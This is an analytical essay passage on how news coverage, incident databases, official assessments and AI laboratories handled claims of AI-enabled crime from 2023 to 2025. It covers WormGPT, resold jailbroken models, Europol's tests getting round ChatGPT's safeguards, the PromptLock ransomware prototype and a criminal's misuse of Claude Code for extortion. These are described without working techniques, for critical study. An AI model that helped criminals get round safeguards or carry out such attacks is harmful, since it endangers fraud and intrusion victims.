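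Trend Micro's conclusions changed less than its language did. In May 2024, *Back to the Hype* (2024), from what is now the company's TrendAI brand, reported that nobody had seriously tried to build another WormGPT. Sellers had moved to offering access to ordinary models with a working jailbreak, which was much cheaper than training a model. The report predicted that truly disruptive attacks would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) repeated the main finding, that criminals were behind in adopting AI. Weeks later, TrendAI's *Surging Hype* described criminal use as developing "at a blazing pace".

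The January 2026 update opens with even more alarming claims. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that the barrier to entry "has collapsed" and that criminal AI has moved from experiment to industry. Their evidence on chatbots is less alarming. They found no home-made models running on criminals' own machines. Xanthorox, a $300-a-month service whose seller claimed to run it on his own equipment, turned out to be passing requests to one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's. They judged that criminal AI would improve in 2026 but would not "explode". Much of their alarm concerns deepfakes, where the evidence of harm is far stronger. Someone who read only the summary would think criminal chatbots were a bigger threat than the findings support.

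Because criminals were selling jailbroken versions of mainstream models, the safeguards on those models mattered more than the WormGPT story suggested. If criminals had been able to build good models of their own, ChatGPT's refusals would hardly have affected them. Instead they kept relying on models from OpenAI and Google, which those companies could make harder to misuse. News stories about an independent criminal AI therefore drew attention away from mainstream safeguards, the only practical defence.

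### What the coverage told companies to do

Some of the advice that came with the alarm was good, even if belief in WormGPT was a poor reason to follow it. Kelley recommended training staff to recognise fraudulent requests and marking outside emails that imitate a company's own executives. Both measures work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. SIDN, the Dutch organisation that runs the .nl domain, repeated the story uncritically in *Internet crooks and hackers using AI to aid malicious activities*, describing the chatbots as specially trained for attacks. But it also passed on a reminder from the FBI and the Dutch government's security coordinator to take basic precautions.

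Other coverage encouraged organisations to defend against specific threats. Dark Reading's *WormGPT Cybercrime Tool Heralds an Era of AI Malware vs. AI Defenses* told them that the tool would push them to adopt generative AI themselves. The existence of WormGPT was not a reason to use AI to filter email, though doing so may well be sensible. Fraudsters had been writing convincing emails for years, and a new filter is worth its price only if it catches more of them than the old one.

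The value of the story cannot be quantified because nobody recorded how many firms changed their spending in response. The chatbots gave criminals almost no added capability, so money spent only on stopping them was probably wasted in 2023. General protection against email fraud could easily have paid for itself, since Americans lost nearly $3 billion to such fraud that year.

### Did the public panic?

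For most people the answer seems to be no, at least in the Netherlands. The study by Dubèl and colleagues covered the months when WormGPT was on sale and found no clear sign of panic over ChatGPT in Dutch news or public opinion. Its surveys asked a panel of adults the same questions several times, with 1,212 usable respondents in the first survey that asked about ChatGPT and 750 in the last.

| Survey in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Direction of effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
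|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

The last two columns cover only people who had heard of ChatGPT. They were slightly pessimistic throughout, but no more so in the autumn than in the winter. Their mood was lowest in the spring, around the time of a well-publicised open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and had recovered by July and August, when WormGPT was in the news. The averages mix new arrivals with people who had known about ChatGPT for months, so small changes should be read with caution. When the researchers accounted for each person's previous answer, views of ChatGPT's effect on society became slightly more positive over time.

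News coverage followed a similar course. It rose at first and then fell, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT went down while neutral ones became more common. The researchers compared 100 of their language model's ratings with a human's and found good agreement.

To find out whether the news affected people's opinions, the researchers estimated what each person had probably read. They multiplied the number of days a week the person used each news outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet had run in the four weeks before the survey. For tone, they multiplied again by how positive or negative those articles were, and added up the results for all outlets. For example, if a woman reads a newspaper five days a week that has run ten articles with an average tone of −0.2, and visits a news site two days a week that has run 20 articles with an average tone of +0.1, her score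 is 5 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 20 × 0.1, or −6, so her reading was negative on balance.

People with more exposure to the coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among otherwise average respondents who had not heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would find out by the next survey, against 45% of those with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Dutch readers seem to have learned from the news that ChatGPT existed and decided for themselves whether it was dangerous.

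The researchers asked about reading habits only once, at the start, and had no record of which articles anyone opened. Such measurement errors tend to hide real effects, so they could have missed a modest influence. They also note that they could not test whether the news drives panics, because they had not found a panic to study.

The sentiment scores may misrepresent coverage of AI-enabled crime. The language model scored each sentence for its attitude to ChatGPT, and stories about WormGPT usually presented ChatGPT as the safer counterpart. An article that alarmed readers about criminal chatbots could therefore have counted as neutral or even favourable. The survey questions were also about ChatGPT's effect on society, and a respondent could be calm about that but still afraid of fraud.

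American surveys show more movement. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, regularly asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023, in the middle of the WormGPT coverage. There is little reason to credit WormGPT with much of the rise, since the same months brought GPT-4, a widely reported statement on the risk of human extinction and a Hollywood strike partly about AI. The share was still 50% in June 2025, which looks more like settled opinion than a moral panic, since moral panics are supposed to fade quickly.

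Polls that ask about crime in particular find widespread fear. In a Pew survey from August 2024, more than two-thirds of American adults were very or extremely concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024, and 58% said they had encountered financial fraud involving AI. As with McAfee's survey on voice scams, the British figure is better evidence of what people suspect than of what happened to them.

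These fears also predate WormGPT. In 2009, Gallup found that about two-thirds of Americans worried at least occasionally about identity theft. In October 2023, three months after SlashNext's post, the figure was 72%. People already feared having their money stolen through a computer, and with fraud losses in the billions, they had good reason to. The fear of AI-enabled crime is probably more a continuation of that worry than a new one.

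Finally, dramatic stories may distract people from more ordinary harms without changing how frightened they are overall. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this by examining whether talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

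The catastrophic headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Regardless of the headlines, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. These results count against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever was in the news last.

The experiments did not deal with crime, and participants saw only a few headlines, which is very different from a month of coverage. They also measured concern, and a security chief can be equally concerned about criminal chatbots and stolen passwords, but money spent on one is not available for the other. To test for distraction where it would do the most damage, a researcher would have to give security chiefs a fixed budget, show half of them stories like those about WormGPT, and compare how the two groups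 divided the money.

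## How coverage reached regulators and AI laboratories, 2023 to 2025

The American ruling on AI voices in phone calls came 18 days after a single robocall. Official decisions usually follow news stories more slowly, and the link between them is harder to trace. But governments and AI laboratories publish assessments, orders and safety policies, often citing sources, so readers can check whether a story influenced a decision or merely came before it.

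### How news stories become statistics

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and California had compulsory reporting of AI harm, and neither had to publish what it collected. People who want to know which harms are growing therefore turn to databases built from news reports. Two of the main ones are the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit.

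The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only events tagged with an AI-related concept.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
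3. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and severity rating from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
5. The software finds the ten most similar events already on file, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

At no point does anyone check whether the articles are true, and the OECD states openly that it does not verify them.

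A single article can decide the vote in the third step. In 2025 researchers at New York University built PromptLock, a prototype of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that used language models, to show that such a thing was possible. Nobody had attacked anyone with it. The OECD monitor's record, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, has five articles attached. The monitor's models labelled three of them as hazards and two as incidents, because those two described AI ransomware as already doing damage. The monitor therefore lists PromptLock, correctly, as a hazard. If one of the other three articles had also described it loosely enough to be labelled an incident, the monitor would have counted a prototype as an incident.

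The OECD monitor's figures can also include warnings. On 1 December 2026, its list of about 19,500 incidents and hazards included an entry titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI".

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Members of the public and the database's own staff submit reports, and editors decide which ones count as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to exclude a harm that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A second article about the same event becomes another report attached to the existing incident, so twenty stories about one scam count as one incident. Like the OECD, the database records allegations without determining whether they are true.

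These rules prevent double counting, but editors will usually not learn of an event that no outlet covered. What editors choose to look for also affects which incidents they add. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

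### Why the counts follow attention

The number of incidents in such a database is roughly

amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harms that get reported.

A change in the share of thefts that news outlets report can easily be mistaken for a change in the number of thefts. Suppose criminals make a million calls with cloned voices in a year and one in a thousand succeeds, resulting in 1,000 thefts. If news outlets report 1% of them, the database gains 10 incidents. If editors take more interest the next year and report 3%, it gains 30, even though the number of thefts is the same.

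California offers a rare chance to test a count of this kind, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly count of self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for slow reporting raised it to 0.199 at best, which was still not statistically significant. The researchers also used each series to judge what stage the risk had reached, such as spreading fast or under control. The two assessments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

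The comparison slightly understates the database's coverage, because the database also includes crashes in other states and cars that a human driver was supervising. Many of California's reported collisions are also scrapes that no newspaper would cover. But a count that measures car crashes this poorly, even though they are public and leave wreckage, is unlikely to measure fraud any better, because victims often hide it.

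Users of the data try to correct for this, most simply by dividing incident coverage by the total amount of AI news. The OECD reports that incidents have lately received more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits, so its decline doesn't show that AI has become safer.

Abraham and colleagues applied a more ambitious correction to 296 deepfake incidents recorded between 2017 and 2025. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention and the popularity of eight free programs to measure use. After adjusting for both, they found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. They link that date to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, so the cause of the earlier rise is unclear. Adjusting for attention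 may also remove some of the real harm, because people search for "deepfake" partly because deepfakes are hurting more of them.

Mengesha and colleagues are more cautious. They treat the database count as a minimum, estimate use separately, and decline to classify a trend when experts' estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. Their worked example, on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, shows how unstable even a minimum can be. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 entries were single cases or safety tests. A few summarised wider patterns, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, and a single entry of this kind can add thousands of conversations to the count.

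Statistical methods cannot correct some gaps in the incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies told their investors, notes that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that the databases are biased towards sudden and alarming events over slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot. When a bank quietly refunds a cheated customer, neither database records the crime.

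The figures then return to the news without these cautions. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* reported that such fraud was happening "on an industrial scale", citing a "study". The study was the blog post, and its data were mostly news stories. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, is among the researchers who point this out.

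The databases seem to have influenced journalists and researchers more than they influenced official priorities in 2023. Neither Europol's report on ChatGPT that March nor the American executive order that October cites them.

### What the official assessments relied on

Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, said it studied chatbots because ChatGPT was attracting so much public attention. Coverage therefore helped set the agency's agenda, but most of the findings in Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) came from workshops where specialists in organised crime, terrorism and cybercrime tried criminal requests on the chatbot. They found that users could get round many of its safeguards fairly easily. When OpenAI released GPT-4, they checked again, and every misuse they had identified still worked.

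This was first-hand evidence that the safeguards were weak, but it did not show uplift, because no comparison group attempted the same tasks with a search engine. Europol accepted that everything ChatGPT provided was already freely available online, but argued that the chatbot made it easier to find and follow.

The report's 18 footnotes show what sources it used besides its own tests. Seven cite news and magazine articles, two cite security companies and most of the others cite technology companies' announcements. None cites a criminal case. Europol wrote that "malicious actors" had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, but it cited a blog post in which researchers at Check Point, a security vendor, had only shown that this could be done. Examples from criminal forums, which Check Point had published that January, would have been better support.

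Europol predicted in a report that "dark LLMs", chatbots built for crime, might become an important criminal business. The Council of the EU circulated the report to national delegations in May 2023, a month before WormGPT went on sale. Press coverage of WormGPT therefore cannot have started this official worry, though it may have seemed to confirm it.

A year later, Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024* (2024) reported as a finding that malicious language models were "becoming prominent tools" in the market for criminal services. Its examples were services on offer, which are weaker evidence than purchases or crimes. In May 2024, Trend Micro's researchers had found nobody seriously trying to build another WormGPT. Europol still ranked ransomware, child sexual exploitation and online fraud as the main threats, so its doubtful claim about language models did not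 displace the most damaging crimes.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The dangers it listed were help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, automated hacking and evasion of human control, and other sections covered fraud and labels for synthetic media. The order cited laws but no evidence about threats. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. Reed said Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is an AI, and found more to worry about. As with Reagan and *WarGames*, the film probably added urgency to work that officials had already begun. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

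The British government published its evidence before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. One paper gave the intelligence agencies' assessment that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks up to 2025 than to create wholly new ones. A longer discussion paper drew mostly on published research. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the summit was much shorter and cited no sources. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and also mentioned disinformation.

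In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, followed with the most careful of these documents, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, welcomed an official view because real threats are hard to separate from hype when security vendors shape the coverage. The NCSC document names no criminal chatbot and estimates uplift separately for three groups of attackers and five stages of an attack. Novices would gain most in deceiving people and stealing passwords, though from a low base, and nothing in moving through a network once inside. Organised criminals would gain only minimally in making malicious software.

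The NCSC also attached probabilities to its words, which makes its forecasts easier to judge fairly. On the British intelligence community's scale, "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80% to 90% and "unlikely" 25% to 35%. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, called fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish "unlikely" before 2027. That left roughly a three-in-ten chance that they would happen, and the report warned that technical surprise was likely.

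Readers cannot check the classified part of this evidence. Vendors also had some influence on it, because the NCSC combines intelligence with "industry knowledge" and open sources. The assessment's first key judgment was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, though unevenly. The NCSC's press release put a rise in the "global ransomware threat" in its headline, and its opening summary mentioned the increase but not the unevenness. The agency's chief executive, Lindy Cameron, was more measured in the same announcement. Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI* quotes her calling the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

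| Document | Main point about criminal AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Europol, March 2023 | ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get round | Staff tests, plus press and vendor sources |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Weapons, automated hacking and loss of control are the gravest risks | None cited |
| Bletchley papers, autumn 2023 | AI will mostly amplify existing risks | Intelligence and published research |
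| NCSC, January 2024 | AI will increase attacks, but unevenly, and will help most with deception | Intelligence, industry, academic and open sources |
| Europol, 2024 | Criminal chatbots are "becoming prominent tools" | Examples of services on offer |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Attackers will exploit known flaws faster | Intelligence, industry, academic and open sources |

The assessments that relied on tests or intelligence mostly led to general defensive measures. The NCSC advised organisations to follow its existing ransomware guidance and install security updates quickly. Europol's requests have grown. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), which names AI beside encryption in its subtitle, calls for police to have their own AI tools, for customer data to be kept longer and for better lawful access to that data. Some of these powers would apply far beyond AI-enabled crime, as did those that Lavorgna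 found British speakers linking to "cyber-organised crime".

### What the laboratories chose to guard against

News coverage of AI misuse in 2023 emphasized deepfakes, scam emails and criminal chatbots. AI laboratories' first risk frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous, had different priorities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published that September, concentrated on catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as a leading example, and on models that could act by themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December, covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

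Ordinary fraud and sexual deepfakes appeared in neither list, because the frameworks covered only harm on an enormous scale. OpenAI's definition required hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe injury of many people. The companies dealt with lesser crimes, such as classmates making fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl, through usage rules, filters and account bans. These measures attracted less attention from governments than the frameworks did.

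Persuasion was the category most closely tied to news coverage, since fear of AI propaganda peaked before the 2024 elections. OpenAI dropped it from the framework in April 2025 and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. The company did not cite the quiet elections as its reason, but the timing is consistent with the fear having faded. The revised framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's October 2024 revision likewise set firm thresholds for weapons and for AI doing AI research, and kept cyberattacks under review.

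Both companies tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. They define a dangerous ability, test each new model for it, and require stronger protection if the model has the ability or comes so close that they can't rule it out. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "high" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. This added help is called uplift, and the coverage of WormGPT included no measurement of it. Frightening headlines can persuade a company to track a new category of risk, but they don't affect whether a model reaches a threshold.

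The companies write their own tests and decide which results count as dangerous. They also have a commercial reason to sound worried, since a model that might help build weapons sounds powerful, which makes their warnings a form of criti-hype. But in 2024 OpenAI published results showing that its model was not much help, which a company that was only advertising would have little reason to do.

Laboratories also create coverage when they disclose misuse. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that they had closed accounts linked to state-backed hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI added that its models gave the hackers only limited help beyond what other tools offered. News reports of such disclosures are then used as data on incidents. Atherton's list for the summer of 2026, for example, includes Google's allegation that a group had used its Gemini model to build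 phishing sites. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, cautions that companies' figures on misuse partly reflect how hard they looked for it. Anthropic's 2025 misuse reports had an even larger effect on news coverage.

### The biological weapons alarm

The fear that chatbots would help people make biological weapons is the best documented case of an alarm that led to tests. In June 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The researchers found the chatbots' answers alarming. *Science* magazine ran the headline "Could chatbots help devise the next pandemic virus?"

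The exercise had the same weakness as the test of WormGPT's scam email. There was no comparison group limited to a search engine, and nobody checked whether the chatbots' advice would have worked in practice. The exercise showed that the safeguards were poor, but not that the chatbots would make an attack any easier.

AI companies were already concerned, and the warning the press amplified came partly from them. Outside experts had tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours working with biosecurity specialists on its own models. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack. That month, seven companies promised the White House they would test for such risks.

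In October the RAND Corporation published preliminary findings from a study of whether chatbots could help plan an attack. *The Guardian* reported that they could. Two weeks later Biden signed his executive order, which included measures on AI and biological risk. No public document shows that either the MIT exercise or the RAND findings prompted those measures, and officials had been drafting the order for months.

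The full RAND results, published in January 2024, were much less alarming. Small teams had up to seven weeks, and no more than 80 hours per person, to plan a fictional attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were without knowing how the teams had produced them. The scores were poor in every group, with no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model.

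A few days later, OpenAI published a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift and said it was not statistically significant. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that this conclusion depended on a strict correction for measuring many outcomes. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome measured. With about 25 people in each half of each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

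By 2025 the results had changed. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on a test of practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22%. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt had co-founded, helped write the test. In Anthropic's own trial, participants drew up plans on paper. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, though each group had at most about ten people. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but did not conclude that it definitely had. It released Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters that block dangerous biological requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July.

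Alarm probably helped bring about the tests that later justified these safeguards, although news coverage was only part of it. OpenAI introduced its 2024 trial as a response to concerns from researchers and policymakers, and cited the executive order. This is unusually direct evidence that official attention influenced a laboratory's work. The early trials also gave later researchers methods to build on and results to compare with their own, although the comparison is rough because the trials used different tasks and scoring. If the companies had waited until a model looked dangerous to design tests, they would have had to decide on safeguards while still arguing about how to measure the danger.

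Paying for tests was a sound response to a warning nobody could yet confirm, since the results would be useful whether or not the warning proved right. Filters defend against specific threats, but Anthropic found that an early version increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

The case for the filters also depends on how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group, had 153 novices attempt real but harmless laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. Only 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without finished the main sequence of tasks, though those with the models did slightly better on most individual steps. This suggests that written tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner. The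 result is weaker evidence about trained biologists or later models, and a company that waits for laboratory proof of danger would get it only after releasing the model.

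## Claims of AI-run crime in 2025

The criminal chatbots of 2023 were supposed to help people commit crimes, but by 2025 the headlines were about AI that carried out crimes itself. Four such claims were widely covered that year. A university paper blamed AI for four-fifths of ransomware attacks, a security vendor announced the first AI-powered ransomware, and Anthropic twice reported that hackers had used its Claude models to break into organisations. All four came from organisations that stood to gain from the attention, but the evidence behind them varied widely.

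### The 80% figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel et al., 2025) linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to AI. The April 2025 working paper carried the name of MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. Two of its four authors, Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker, belonged to the school's cybersecurity research programme. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for estimating cyber risk, and one of them had co-founded the company.

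The authors labelled certain gangs as AI users and counted every attack by those gangs. They did not report checking any single attack for signs of AI. They did not define what made a gang "AI-enabled", but the paper's tables and footnotes show how they reached the total.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited beside the gang's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
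| Akira | 314 | Web page calling the gang "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Vendor's post about stopping one of its attacks |
| DragonForce | 84 | Vendor's page about one of its attacks |
| Funksec | 74 | Vendor's report on its use of AI |
| Play | 340 | None (left out of the 2,272) |
| Medusa | 199 | None (left out of the 2,272) |

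The first eight rows add up to 2,272, and all ten add up to exactly 2,811, so the supposed total of all recorded attacks covered only ten gangs. Other counts of ransomware attacks in 2024 exceeded 5,000, so the eight gangs' share would have been less than half even if they had used AI every time. The paper also calls all ten gangs "AI associated", and if that label is right for Play and Medusa too, the same method gives a share of 100%.

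The dates are also wrong. Siegel and colleagues say the 2,811 attacks occurred in 2023 and 2024, but their table lists 4,534 attacks by the eight gangs over those two years. It also lists 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, although the gang began in February 2024, according to the government advisory they cite for it.

For four of the eight gangs, which account for three-quarters of the supposedly AI-enabled attacks, the only source listed is an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, a post for the security vendor Socket. Only the source for Funksec has a title that presents the gang as already using AI, and Funksec accounts for 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks.

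Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors many of these gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" in late October. The paper claimed that the gang REvil had used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont denied this and pointed out that REvil was running before the boom in generative AI. Marcus Hutchins, who became known in 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware, which the paper lists as an example of an AI-powered attack, objected that the paper seemed to count a gang if its members used AI "for anything in any capacity". He had tracked many of the named gangs in his work and said they did not use AI. He added that several had closed before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out.

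The paper mentions the defunct gangs in its account of what AI-powered ransomware can do, but the authors did not include them in the 2,272. Hutchins's last objection therefore damages the authors' credibility more than their arithmetic. Some of the eight gangs probably did use AI a little. Messages leaked from BlackBasta in February 2025 show members using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing letters in English. But using a chatbot to draft letters does not make a gang's attacks "AI-Driven", as the paper's subtitle called them.

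### How the figure spread

The claim became stronger as it was repeated, starting within the paper itself. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the summary AI "drives 80%" of them. MIT Sloan then published a blog post headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to The Register's coverage, excerpted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

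On 11 September, Çelebi (2025) reported a "sharp increase" in ransomware attacks that used AI in *MIT Sloan*, an article for the technology site Dataconomy. The same day, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the site SecureWorld, that the statistic "isn't theoretical", and quoted Siegel but no outside expert. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, presented the share of ransomware that did not use AI as surprisingly small.

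The paper was publicly available throughout, and a reporter could have found the problem by adding up one column. MIT had taken it offline by 31 October, soon after Beaumont's criticism, and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel said an updated version was on its way. He said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare. These claims are much more modest than the one in the subtitle. MIT does not appear to have published a revised version since.

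Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* notes that the same reporter wrote both TechRadar articles. The second mentioned that several outlets had cited the paper, but not that TechRadar was one of them, and the first did not link to the correction.

Safe Security had a commercial interest in the paper's recommendations. Siegel and colleagues recommended AI-driven risk estimation, which the company sells, and cited its blog in support. Companies also pay to take part in the MIT programme that published the paper. Gooding does not call this arrangement unethical, but she argues that readers took MIT's name as a sign of independent review, which the paper never had.

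Security chiefs were already worried about AI-enabled ransomware. Gooding cites a survey of 1,100 security leaders, paid for by the vendor CrowdStrike, in which 38% ranked it as their top concern. The survey measured their fears and was not evidence of such attacks. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that intruders mainly got in with stolen passwords or through unrepaired software flaws. One of the MIT paper's recommendations, automatic software repair, would have helped with this. But the paper presented even this basic maintenance as a reason to buy AI, when a company could have turned on the updates it already had.

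### PromptLock

In the last week of August 2025, ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced the first known AI-powered ransomware and named it PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus software to check.

ESET cautioned in the same announcement that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. This was correct, as PromptLock was the New York University (NYU) prototype built by the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a notice from NYU's engineering school, Tandon, says that ESET learned of this two days after its announcement. ESET added the news to its post on 3 September.

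It also insisted that PromptLock was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. This is defensible as a description of software, but PromptLock had no victims, and many readers will take "ransomware" to mean a crime that had one.

Even after the correction, the caveat that PromptLock was a research project reached only some readers. The OECD monitor's entry, which classes PromptLock as a hazard, draws on five articles published between 4 and 6 September, after ESET updated its post. PCMag Australia's headline called PromptLock "just a research project", and The Register and CyberScoop also explained where it came from. But on 6 September the South African broadcaster eNCA ran the headline "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered". Its article was one of two that the monitor's models labelled as incidents. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, an article on military hacking, later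 listed PromptLock first among its "recent cases". The list also includes an American air force wargame, so "cases" did not have to mean crimes, but a hurried reader could easily think it did.

Stories that presented PromptLock as a crime were wrong about the timing more than the kind of threat. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker found in a customer's network in May 2026, with around a dozen AI agents writing and testing malicious software. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. The case only partly matches the warning, because the agents produced the criminal's tools, whereas the NYU prototype used a model during the attack itself. Still, it came about nine months after ESET's announcement, soon enough to benefit a firm that had responded by improving its general defences.

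### Extortion at 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in the same week as ESET's announcement, described a real criminal who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic wrote that this had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. It gave the range of ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage, but mentioned demands above $500,000 in another. It did not say whether anyone paid.

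The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted at least 17 organizations", without the word "potentially". It also repeated Anthropic's description of the case as "unprecedented".

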